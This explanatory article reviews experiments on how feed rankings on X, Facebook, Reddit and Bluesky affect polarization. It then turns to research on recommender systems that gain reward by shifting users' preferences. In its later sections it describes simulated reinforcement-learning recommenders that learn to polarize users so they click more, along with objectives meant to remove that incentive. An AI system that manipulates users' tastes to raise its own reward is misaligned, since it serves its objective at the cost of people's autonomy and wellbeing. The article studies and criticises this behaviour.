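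Zielnicki and colleagues expect that higher retention reflects some benefit to members, but they make no precise claim about its size, because recommendations may raise viewing in some ways that are better for members than others.

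## What have experiments on live feeds found?

Researchers have to combine a randomised test with surveys to learn whether a ranking changes people's moods or their opinions of political opponents. Several teams have done this on live platforms since 2020, first with Meta's cooperation and later without any platform's permission.

Much of this research concerns affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other. Researchers usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 30 has a gap of 45 degrees.

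### Switching off the ranking on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms, and the political content they saw changed substantially. But *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Guess and colleagues (2023) detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes. Other experiments in the same project limited reshared posts, demoted sources that shared the user's politics, or removed political adverts. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of these detectably changed polarization either.

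These results are evidence against the claim that replacing Facebook's ranking with a chronological feed would soon make people less hostile. They are weaker evidence about the effect of any single feature of the ranking, because the chronological feed changed several things at once. For example, it cut the time people spent on Facebook but showed them a larger share of posts from untrustworthy sources. A benefit from one change could have offset a harm from another.

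Researchers have also argued about the comparison group. After the election, Facebook temporarily changed its ranking to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that Guess and colleagues had not accounted for this series of emergency measures, which reduced the amount of misinformation.

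The random split still made the two groups comparable, since both lived through the same weeks. But for part of the study, the chronological feed was compared with an unusually cautious ranking. This matters most for the finding about untrustworthy sources, which might have been different under Facebook's everyday ranking. It's harder to say how the emergency measures affected the results on attitudes, because the objection is about misinformation and includes no new evidence about opinions.

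### Switching the ranking on and off on X

In 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed, For You, and a chronological one, Following. Gauthier and colleagues used this setting to run an experiment without the company's help. They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov, randomly assigned them to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

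About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed before the study, so the researchers could run two experiments at once. They compared people who switched feeds with people who stayed, separately for the 1,206 who started on the chronological feed and the 3,759 who started on the ranked feed.

| Outcome | Switching the ranking on (SD) | Switching it off (SD) |
|---|---|---|
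| Engagement | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11* | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump is unacceptable | +0.08* | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12* | +0.01 |
| All opinions on policy and current news | +0.12* | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low well-being | +0.03 | +0.01 |

*\* Statistically significant at the 5% level.*

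Switching on the ranking moved opinions in a conservative direction, but switching it off didn't move them back. Of the people who switched it on, 25% considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The change seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

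The researchers asked participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed. News organisations wrote 27% of the posts in the chronological feeds but 11% in the ranked feeds. Political activists wrote 22% of the posts in the chronological feeds and 27% in the ranked feeds. The ranking increased the share of conservative posts by 2.9 percentage points and that of liberal posts by 1.0.

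People who switched the ranking on also started to follow more conservative activists. This changed their chronological feeds too, because those feeds consist of posts from followed accounts. If they had gone back to the chronological feed after the study, conservative accounts would have written about 24% of its posts, compared with 15% for people who had never switched. People who switched the ranking off hardly changed whom they followed, so they continued to see accounts they might have discovered through the ranking.

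### What this means for the Meta results

Guess and colleagues only tested switching Meta's ranking off. On X, switching the ranking off also left attitudes unchanged, even though switching it on had changed them. We therefore can't tell from the Meta result whether Facebook's ranking influenced people's opinions when they first used it, or over the years that followed.

On X, the difference between the effects of switching the ranking on and switching it off is unlikely to be just noise. Across all policy and news opinions, the estimated effect of switching it off has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06 SD. If switching it off fully reversed the effect of switching it on, the effect would be −0.12 SD, far outside this range.

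But people who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more likely to use X for news than the other users. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could still contribute to it. A better test would switch the ranking on for people who had been using the chronological feed, then switch it off again for a random half of them, but nobody in this experiment went through both changes.

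The earlier deactivation experiments weakly support the explanation about followed accounts. People who left Facebook before the 2018 elections lost contact with the accounts they followed and became less polarized, but they also lost everything else on Facebook.

Even if the explanation is right, it doesn't show that Facebook's ranking had changed opinions by 2020. In 2023 X promoted conservative content, but another platform might promote something else or nothing in particular. The asymmetry is also no reason to dismiss the Meta result on affective polarization, because neither switch had a detectable effect on affective polarization on X.

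However, very small effects could have gone unnoticed. The confidence interval for the effect of switching the ranking on, measured by the index of partisanship and affective polarization, runs from about −0.04 to 0.03 standard deviations. Some effects that researchers have since found with other rankings would fall within that range.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching between ranked and chronological feeds changes many kinds of post at once. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed the position of only one kind of political post. Their browser extension intercepted the For You feed before it appeared on screen and used a language model to check each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility toward the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition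 to cooperation between parties. The extension then moved posts up or down if they expressed at least four of the eight.

The experiment took place in the summer of 2024 and lasted ten days, with no changes for the first three. The 1,256 participants who finished it were American Democrats and Republicans whose feeds contained at least some politics. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), gives these results for how participants felt about the opposing party:

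| Experiment | Participants | Change in hostile posts seen | Change in warmth toward opponents (degrees) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | 727 | −91% | +2.1 | 0.2 to 4.1 |
| More hostile posts | 529 | +23% | −2.5 | −4.8 to −0.2 |

Each interval comes close to zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence. Together they are more convincing, because two separate experiments moved feelings by similar amounts in opposite directions. Most participants (74%) said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

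The similar size of the two effects is surprising, because the cut in hostile posts was about four times as large as the increase. The estimates may be too imprecise to show a real difference. The kinds of posts may also matter, since the extension demoted hostile posts from both sides but the ones it added matched the participant's own politics. Attacks on the other party by people one agrees with might make one feel colder toward that party than other hostile posts do.

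Participants also answered short surveys inside the feed. Those who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale and their sadness about 4 points lower, while both ratings rose by similar amounts among those who saw more. These differences had disappeared by the survey at the end of the study. Feelings toward the other party still differed then, but the researchers measured them only a day after the reranking stopped.

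It's less clear how the change would affect engagement with a platform. The 2024 version reports no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. But according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which covered the published article, participants who were shown less political hostility spent slightly less time on X and liked fewer posts.

### Five rankings on three platforms

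In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a longer and broader trial, Stray and colleagues used a browser extension to change what 9,386 American adults saw on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. They tested five rankings, three chosen through a competition, against a control group that kept each platform's own ranking. All five used language models to promote or add posts that the designers expected to inform people or reduce hostility. Google's Jigsaw unit, whose software powered two of the rankings, helped pay for the project.

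The researchers surveyed participants when they joined, again in the week before the November election, and again shortly before the January inauguration. They also recorded how long participants actively used each platform on their computers.

| Ranking | Polarization (SD) | User experience (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote constructive posts | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
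| Promote constructive posts and demote toxic ones | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | −0.22* | +0.48* |
| Insert posts that challenge political stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | −0.14 | +0.36* |
| Insert posts likely to appeal to both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51* |
| Add news from reliable outlets | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | −0.04 | +0.19 |
| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | −0.20* | +0.32* |

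*\* Statistically significant at the 5% level.*

All five estimates point toward lower polarization, but the trial was too small to show which ranking worked best. The combined effect would move someone from the 50th percentile of polarization to about the 49th. On the thermometer, the gap between ratings of the parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of around 40. That change was not quite statistically significant on its own, only when combined with answers to a question about how comfortable people were having friends from each party.

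Stray and colleagues equate the 1.5 degrees with two and a half years of the long-run rise in American polarization, which is about 0.6 degrees a year. This helps convey the size of the effect, but it doesn't mean that feeds caused the rise. They also call the effect similar to the 2.1 degrees in Piccardi's experiment, but that comparison is loose. Piccardi measured only warmth toward opponents, while about half of the change in the new trial came from participants feeling cooler toward their own party.

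The polarization result could also be due to chance, because the team had registered ten main outcomes in advance. If none of the rankings had any effect and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one significant result. A strict correction for testing ten outcomes would require a p-value below 0.005, and the p-value for polarization is about 0.02. Chance is a less likely explanation, though, because most of the rankings were designed to change polarization and all five estimates agree in direction.

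The evidence that the new rankings worsened user experience is stronger, with a p-value of about 0.002. The user-experience questions asked whether people had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, been negatively affected, or seen content that was bad for the world. The decline came mostly from the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. News can be depressing, and the stereotype ranking removed political posts that people might have valued. Promoting constructive posts while demoting toxic ones reduced polarization without a detectable decline in user experience, which makes it the most promising of the five.

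The researchers found no detectable effect on well-being (−0.003 SD, with a confidence interval of about −0.04 to 0.03). In another study, people who left Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.060 SD. An improvement that large would probably have shown up here, though that study measured mood somewhat differently. Knowledge of the news, empathy with opponents and support for partisan violence didn't detectably change either. General trust in other people rose slightly.

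### Did people really spend more time on X?

Participants averaged about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit, counting only active use on a computer. The combined changes are therefore about −7% on Facebook, +11% on X and −11% on Reddit. Stray and colleagues call these changes small, but few companies would agree.

The headline figures for time may also contain an error. The paper gives almost exactly the same numbers for all five rankings together as for the two that promote constructive posts: −0.37 minutes on Facebook, +0.32 on X and −0.20 on Reddit. The simple averages of the five separate estimates are −0.29, +0.13 and −0.12. A combined estimate needn't equal the simple average, but the close match with the figures for the two constructive rankings suggests that the researchers may have reported the result for those two as the result for all five.

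The separate estimates show that the effect depends on both the ranking and the platform. Two rankings significantly increased time on X, and one significantly reduced it. If the increases are real, X's own ranking was not maximizing desktop use, and a platform can sometimes reduce hostility without losing attention. But people may have shifted some of that time from their phones, where the extension didn't record use.

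### A feed that limits extreme users

The social network Bluesky lets outsiders design their own feeds, so researchers can build every ranking they want to compare. For an experiment published in *Nature* in 2026, William Brady and colleagues built three feeds and assigned each of 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of them for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement and another was chronological. The third, called "diversified extremity", gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post unusually often.

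According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, moral outrage and political content were about 37% more common in the engagement feed than in the chronological one before the election, and nearly 80% more common afterwards. People on the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile toward political opponents, and they underestimated how inappropriate other users found toxic posts. But they didn't post, like or share differently from the other groups.

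The diversified feed contained less toxic content than the engagement feed, which mainly confirms that the software worked as intended. The more informative findings are that people on the diversified feed judged other users' norms more accurately and, after the election, enjoyed Bluesky more than people on the engagement feed.

That result seems to conflict with the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, where user experience got worse. The results may differ because Brady's team compared the diversified feed with an engagement ranking it had built itself, whereas Stray's team compared its rankings with ones that large companies had refined for years. Bluesky's users also lean left, so they may react differently from people on X or Facebook.

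### When everybody gets the new ranking

A few thousand participants are a tiny share of a large platform's users, so almost everything they read comes from people whose own feeds haven't changed. This limits the interference that makes two groups in a company's A/B test more alike, but the trial also doesn't measure most of what would happen if the platform adopted the ranking for everyone.

Let *Y*(*r*, *s*) be the average outcome for someone with ranking *r* when a share *s* of all users has the new ranking. A small trial and a full launch have different effects:

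effect in a small trial = *Y*(new, 0) − *Y*(old, 0)

effect of a full launch = *Y*(new, 1) − *Y*(old, 0)

The difference between the two is *Y*(new, 1) − *Y*(new, 0), which is how much the outcome changes for someone who already has the new ranking when everyone else gets it too. Suppose a ranking narrows the thermometer gap by 1.5 degrees in a trial. If other people start to write friendlier posts after a full launch, and this narrows the gap by another degree, the total reduction would be 2.5 degrees. If people instead learn to disguise hostile posts so that the software promotes them, and this widens the gap by a degree, the total reduction would be only 0.5 degrees.

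Stray and colleagues expect the effect to grow. They cite evidence that less polarized people share less polarizing material, and they think journalists and politicians would change their style to suit a ranking that rewards constructive posts. Both are plausible, but their trial can't test either. It involved only 9,386 people, too few to give creators a reason to change what they wrote.

Creators might also adapt in unwanted ways. While preparing the trial, the team dropped a classifier meant to recognise nuance because it mostly responded to comment length. If a platform had used that classifier in its ranking, people could have gained a larger audience just by writing more.

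A simulation suggests that the effect of a full launch may also depend on timing. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), giving everyone a chronological feed reduced engagement by an average of 1.5 retweets per user, but engagement rose in about a third of the simulated months. The simulation covers only retweets, and it assumes that people would see posts from prominent accounts they had retweeted the month before. Still, the result is a reason for caution about trials that run for a single month or only around an election.

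A platform could measure some of these wider effects by randomly assigning ranking methods to whole regions or groups of friends. People in each group would read posts by others whose feeds are ranked the same way. This works less well where friendships cross group boundaries, and it can't capture how national politicians or celebrities would respond.

### How long is long enough?

Stray and colleagues argue that their trial probably lasted long enough for users to settle into the new rankings, which industry experience suggests takes about three months. That may be true of the recorded behaviour, which covers the whole trial, but it's less convincing for polarization. The polarization estimate combines both follow-up surveys, and 60% of the responses came from the one before the election. By then, nobody had used a new ranking for as long as nine weeks, and three of the five rankings had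 started only in October.

Other trials were even shorter, and all of them studied Americans. One expert who commented on Piccardi's experiment for Science Media Centre Spain called for longer studies on more platforms and in other countries that also measure further outcomes, such as trust in institutions.

### Phones and missing participants

Browser extensions change feeds only on computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. Participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge had to do at least 30% of their social media use on a computer, but the rest could be on phones, where their feeds were unchanged. Nobody knows whether the effect on polarization is proportional to exposure, but if it is, and participants did half of their scrolling on a phone, the full effect would be about 0.054 SD instead of 0.027.

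Gauthier and colleagues avoided this problem by using X's own setting. But they had to rely mostly on participants to report whether they had stayed on the assigned feed, and 85% said they had done so always or most of the time.

Participants also drop out. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, 9,386 met the requirements for the analysis, including keeping it for at least a week. Only 3,739 answered the last survey. Response rates were similar across the groups, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out bias. If 100 people leave each group, but those leaving the treatment group are angry about the new ranking and those leaving the control group are just busy, the remaining treatment group will look calmer even if the ranking made no one calmer.

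The researchers looked for signs of this in participants' politics, income, earlier social media use and other characteristics, and found none. Gauthier and colleagues recalculated their results under pessimistic assumptions about who had left, and their conclusions held. Neither check measures how the new feeds would affect people who wouldn't join such a study.

### Effects from before the trial

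The problem with the Meta results applies to every trial of people who already use a platform. Earlier rankings may have equally influenced both groups' opinions and which accounts they followed, so comparing the groups would not show this influence.

The people on X who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one come closest to showing the effect of first exposure. But Twitter had introduced its ranked feed in 2016, so many of them may have already tried and rejected it. To measure first exposure properly, a platform would have to assign new users to different rankings on the day they opened their accounts, and researchers would have to follow them for years, including those who left.

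## When a recommender changes what people want, can that be measured and judged?

On X, people who turned on algorithmic ranking changed some of their political opinions and began to follow different accounts. Such effects complicate judging a feed by whether it gives users what they want, because a recommender can do well by that standard either by finding things people like or by changing what they like. A preference shift is a change that recommendations cause in what a user wants. It needn't be bad, since a listener may be glad that a streaming service gave them a taste for jazz. Researchers therefore have to work out both how large a shift is and whether causing it was acceptable.

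### How a system can gain by changing its users

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use causal influence diagrams to find out what a system could gain by influencing. Such a diagram has a node for the system's decision, a node for its reward, and nodes for everything else that matters, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. A feed's diagram would include these causal links:

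- The recommendation and the user's state (tastes, opinions and mood) both affect how the user responds.
- The response, such as a click, determines the system's reward.
- The recommendation also affects the user's state the next time they open the app.

Today's recommendation can therefore raise the reward either by winning a click today or by changing the user's tastes so that they click more tomorrow. Everitt and colleagues say there is an instrumental control incentive when influencing something, here the user's tastes, is a means to a higher reward. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through the thing influenced, to the reward. The diagram doesn't show how strong the incentive is.

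The user's tastes need their own node because clicks don't fully reveal them. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. Their records are identical, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. So a platform can change people's tastes without having any record of what those tastes are.

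### Ten days of music or outrage

Suppose a system recommends one video a day, and its reward is the chance that the user watches to the end. The user likes music videos, which earn 0.6 a day. Outrage videos earn only 0.4 a day at first, but after three days the user acquires a taste for them, and they earn 0.9 a day from then on. Over ten days, music earns 10 × 0.6 = 6.0, while outrage earns 3 × 0.4 + 7 × 0.9 = 7.5. A system that maximises the ten-day total will choose outrage.

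The result depends on whose tastes supply the score:

| Tastes used to score each day | Ten days of music | Ten days of outrage |
|---|---|---|
| The user's tastes on that day | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| The user's original tastes | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| The user's tastes on the last day | 6.0 | 9.0 |

Outrage is the worse choice by a third when judged by the user's original tastes, but the better choice by half when judged by the tastes it produces. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that recommenders trained on engagement over time implicitly use the first row, because every click reflects the user's tastes at that moment.

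They also prove a general result for a simple case in which people have one of two sets of tastes and can't return to the first after changing to the second. If the average reward after the change can exceed the best average available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change. In the example, the average reward can reach 0.9 after the change but at most 0.6 without it, and recommending outrage yields more total reward than recommending music once the system plans more than five days ahead.

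Planning of this kind usually involves reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Most recommenders only predict the user's immediate response. But *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) warns that a change in how engineers train a system can expose an incentive that had no effect before. For example, suppose a company has many ranking algorithms that each optimize only for the next click. If it tries each one for two months and keeps those with the highest retention, it could end up with one that changes users profitably.

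### From simulated users to real ones

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a standard reinforcement learning method would find such a strategy. Their recommender offered simulated users 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user, for instance, had a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Seeing articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click on articles from their own side.

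The recommender first identified each user's political side. It then showed left-wing users mostly right-wing articles, although they seldom clicked on them, and later got more clicks from the stronger partisanship this produced. It exploited every type of user except centrists. The researchers had built the polarizing effect into the simulation, loosely basing it on studies of real social media users. The result is therefore good evidence that ordinary software can discover such an effect without anyone intending it to, but it doesn't show how strong the effect is in people.

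Simulated users based on language models have a similar limitation. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 of them browsed a service that recommended only action and horror films. They came to rate those genres higher, especially after more than 20 pages. Their ratings of most of the genres that were very different fell. This resembles the exposure effect, people's tendency to like what they see often. But the language models may have learned about that effect from text, so their behaviour can't independently confirm it.

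There is much less evidence from real users. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues wrote in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted or manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. The experiment on X has since shown that a ranking can change attitudes, but not that the ranking did so because the change was profitable. Kasirzadeh and Evans propose a stricter test for that, under which a system exploits its influence on users if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned to make if recommendations didn't affect preferences. Outsiders can't run that comparison on a commercial feed.

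Lasting changes in behaviour can also come from what the algorithm learns about users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a large field experiment on a short-video platform, which ran a "sleep reminder" campaign to reduce late-night use. The campaign raised late-night engagement by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment. The researchers' explanation is that the campaign exposed people to content they already had a taste for, and the algorithm learned this from their responses and kept recommending more of it. If so, users' tastes may not have changed.

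A platform could separate the two explanations by randomly giving half its users more of one kind of video for a month. It would then show both halves the same randomly chosen videos, so that what users had watched earlier could not affect what they were shown. If the first half then finished 26% of the videos of that kind and the other half 20%, the 6-point difference would be a preference shift. The five-week Netflix experiment by Zielnicki and colleagues, which gave randomly chosen groups more titles of a particular kind, could have served as the first stage of such a test.

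### Does it help to plan less far ahead?

The simplest remedy is to shorten the horizon over which the system maximizes reward. In the ten-day example, a recommender that maximizes only today's reward compares 0.6 with 0.4 and picks music every day. A short horizon also rules out any influence that takes longer than the horizon to achieve.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues show why this isn't a general solution: some kinds of influence increase reward at first but reduce it later. Suppose a misleading headline earns 0.7 on the first day, but the user then trusts the feed less, and from the next day headlines earn 0.4 and music only 0.3. A short-sighted system will pick the headline every day and earn 4.3 over ten days, while music every day would have earned 6.0. A system that planned ahead would avoid this loss, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait. A short horizon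 protects users from influence that benefits the platform slowly, while a long one protects them from influence that benefits it quickly but eventually harms it. Neither protects users from influence that benefits the platform both immediately and in the long term.

### Staying close to a "safe" course

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues let the system plan ahead but penalise it for moving users' preferences away from a course that its designers consider safe. They measure the departure by asking how much less the same recommendations would be worth to someone whose tastes had followed the safe course:

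departure = value of the recommendations by the user's actual tastes − their value by the safe tastes

If the safe course is to keep the original tastes, the departure in the ten-day example is 7.5 − 4.0 = 3.5 for outrage and zero for music. In training, the system's score is a weighted sum of the two kinds of value. With both weights set to 1, music scores 6.0 + 6.0 = 12.0 and outrage scores 7.5 + 4.0 = 11.5, so the system picks music. If the weight on the original tastes fell below 0.75 and the other weight stayed at 1, it would pick outrage.

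People's tastes also change without a feed, so the researchers propose a second safe course, called natural preference shifts. Ideally, this would be how a person's tastes develop if they could see and consider everything available. Nobody can observe that, so they instead use the tastes a person would develop with random recommendations.

A platform has to predict all this before it launches a new ranking. The method trains a model on past recommendations and choices to infer each user's current tastes and how they change. It then simulates the same users under the new ranking. To infer tastes from choices, the designers must assume how tastes lead to choices, for example that people usually but not always pick what they like best.

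The researchers tested the approach on simulated users, whose true tastes they knew. Higher scores are better in each column:

| Recommender | Value by current tastes | Value by original tastes | Value by tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

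Without a penalty, the long-horizon system won the most engagement but gave users recommendations that their original selves would have found worthless. With the penalty, engagement fell, but users' original selves would have valued the recommendations more. Since the penalised systems were trained to do well on the last two columns, their higher scores there mainly confirm that the training worked. The loss of engagement is more informative. The paper calls it slight, but a fall from 7.49 to 5.28 is about 30%, which few companies would accept voluntarily.

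Those figures come from systems trained on the true simulated users. A real platform would have to rely on a model of its users, and in the simulation such a model overestimated the worst system, a long-horizon recommender without a penalty. The estimated combined score was 7.17, when the true score was 3.36. The model still correctly ranked the penalised system higher. The simulated users were also built to have tastes that a planning system could exploit, which Carroll and colleagues acknowledge won't be true everywhere.

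### Removing the incentive

Penalizing a recommender for shifting users' preferences requires someone to decide how large the penalty for a given shift should be. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) avoids this by giving the system no credit for rewards it obtains by changing the user. The method is meant for "delicate" states, such as political beliefs, where it is hard to say what outcome is desirable and deliberate influence can easily do harm.

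In their example, a robot is hurrying to an ice-cream cone before it melts. A person blocks the short path, and the robot could push them into a river. The new objective scores each action as if the person would stay put, so the robot gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way round. But if the person falls in by accident, the robot will use the short path.

A recommender would likewise score each possible recommendation with the user's tastes set to what they would have been after some default action. If the default leaves tastes as they are, ten days of outrage score 4.0 and the system picks music. The system can still respond if the user later acquires a taste for political anger from friends, so a path-specific objective differs from an instruction to keep people's tastes constant.

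Everitt and colleagues had earlier suggested a simpler version, which rewards the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, instead of for real clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that such a model goes out of date. Someone who becomes interested in politics on their own would keep getting a feed with little politics. But if engineers update the model from the person's recent clicks, they let the feed's influence back in.

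Path-specific objectives also rest on strong assumptions. The calculation can require a hypothetical user whose habit of opening the app reflects three days of being shown outrage, but whose tastes reflect three days of being shown music. No real user is ever in that position, so beyond a single step even a randomised experiment can't measure the quantity the system should maximise. Engineers have to compute it in a simulation and rely on the simulation being accurate.

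The method also removes only the incentive to influence users, so their tastes must be robust enough that unintended influence does little harm. Farquhar and colleagues call this stability. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people meet influences from many directions. Preferences in their simulation were not stable, because users became more interested in whatever they saw. The new objective slowed this drift without much loss of accuracy, but even completely random recommendations caused some drift.

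### The same numbers, with a Spanish course

The ten-day example could use Spanish lessons instead of outrage. The first three lessons are dull and earn 0.4 each. After that the user can follow a conversation, and each lesson earns 0.9. Every total is the same as before, but most people would think better of a feed that taught someone Spanish than of one that taught them to enjoy outrage.

None of the remedies can distinguish the two, because the numbers don't include what the videos are about. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2024 that changing the story in their own examples, while keeping the mathematics the same, can make an objectionable influence seem welcome. Edelman and colleagues give the historical example of societies that came to reject slavery. A model that contains only preferences represents this change as an arbitrary shift rather than moral progress.

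Choosing the baseline against which to measure a shift raises the same difficulty. Suppose a random feed would have shown the user outrage every other day, so that the third day of outrage fell on day six. Judged by the tastes that feed would have produced, ten days of outrage are worth 6 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.9 = 6.0, so the measured departure is 1.5 instead of 3.5. If the system's score combined only current tastes and this baseline, outrage would beat music by 13.5 to 12.0. An experiment could establish how tastes develop on a random feed, but it couldn't show that a random feed is the right standard, because a taste for outrage would count as "natural" if the catalogue were full of outrage.

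Original tastes aren't neutral either. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, if Bob is a conspiracy theorist when a recommender learns his tastes, one designed to serve those tastes will steer him back to conspiracy theories whenever he loses interest. Existing platforms face this problem in practice because earlier versions of the feed may have shaped the tastes that a new version would treat as original. Sometimes there is no original taste to protect, because people form a preference partly by interacting with the system. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) discusses this process, called preference construction.

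Satisfying someone's original wishes can make them miserable. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that maximised the satisfaction of his original ambition would keep him writing poetry even though he hated it.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found a flaw in each. The most cautious one allows influence only if the user would be at least as well off as without the system, judged by every set of tastes they might come to have. Suppose that without the system the user would find videos worth 0.5 a day, or 5.0 over ten days. Outrage fails the test because it is worth only 4.0 by the user's original tastes. The Spanish course fails for the same reason. In some of the paper's examples, doing nothing is the only policy that passes.

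### What makes an influence manipulative?

To separate the Spanish course from the outrage, we need to say which influences respect a person's autonomy, meaning their ability to direct their life by their own values and reasons. One approach is to check whether the influence is hidden. According to *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018) hold that manipulation must be hidden from the person it targets, while Benn and Lazar (2022) disagree.

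People who take a language course are told what it aims to do, but users of a feed that cultivates outrage normally aren't. Requiring disclosure therefore makes sense if manipulation has to be hidden, but influence can survive disclosure. Many gamblers know that slot machines are designed to keep them playing, and they still keep playing. If the platform told the user on the first day that it planned to give her a taste for outrage, and the plan worked anyway, it would be odd to say that the message had made the plan harmless.

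Ashton and Franklin agree with Benn and Lazar that manipulation can be open, so something other than secrecy has to distinguish it from a film score that openly tries to make the audience cry. They suggest that manipulation occurs when an outside party deliberately changes someone's preferences without that person's permission, in a way that reduces their autonomy. The permission condition explains why a Spanish course someone chose is acceptable. Taken alone, it seems too strict, since a good teacher may give pupils a love of poetry that none of them asked for. The definition therefore depends heavily on what counts as reducing autonomy.

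"Deliberate" is hard to apply to software, because perhaps nobody at the company wanted users to become angrier. Farquhar and colleagues offer a technical substitute, which treats an influence as intentional if the system has an incentive to exert it and does so. This definition would cover the outrage in the ten-day example, but not another case they raise, in which a system recommends the content a user finds most interesting purely to get today's click, and that content also happens to radicalise them. The user would be just as radicalised, and if the company had measured the effect and kept the ranking, the software's lack of incentive would be a weak excuse.

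### What people want to want

Ashton and Franklin argue that a recommender can't tell welcome changes in preference from unwelcome ones without knowing people's meta-preferences, their preferences about their own preferences. For example, people wish they didn't like their guilty pleasures, and they can want to acquire a taste they lack. One author dislikes mushrooms but would prefer to like them, to avoid missing out on dishes that contain them.

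This gives a different verdict on the two ten-day plans. Before the first video, the platform could ask the user whether she would like to become someone who enjoys Spanish conversation, and whether she would like to become someone who enjoys outrage. If she says yes to the first and no to the second, her answers distinguish the two plans, which the totals could not do. Ashton and Franklin compare this with film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content before they watch it. They also suggest that a platform could tell users what it has inferred about them, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and let them say whether that is right.

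Consent of this kind requires the platform to predict how its recommendations will change someone. The best available predictions come from models like the one that gave a system a score of 7.17 when its true score was 3.36. The platform also couldn't ask about every video, so it would have to ask about broad directions of change.

Ashton and Franklin themselves raise the more basic objection that a recommender could change the meta-preferences too. Suppose 15% of users say beforehand that they would like to enjoy political anger more, and after a month of it in their feeds 30% say so, while a randomly chosen comparison group stays at 15%. The feed has changed what people endorse as well as what they like, so their later approval can't show that the change was legitimate. Using only the earlier answers avoids this problem but gives permanent authority to someone's earlier self, as with Bob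 and his conspiracies.

Ashton and Franklin reply that meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences, are more stable than ordinary ones. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. Yet they accept that an experience such as a chronic illness can change meta-preferences too, and then the platform again has to choose between the person's earlier and later wishes. The objection that Edelman and colleagues raise to corrected preferences also applies to meta-preferences, which can themselves be unhealthy. Someone may want to want thinness because of an eating disorder.

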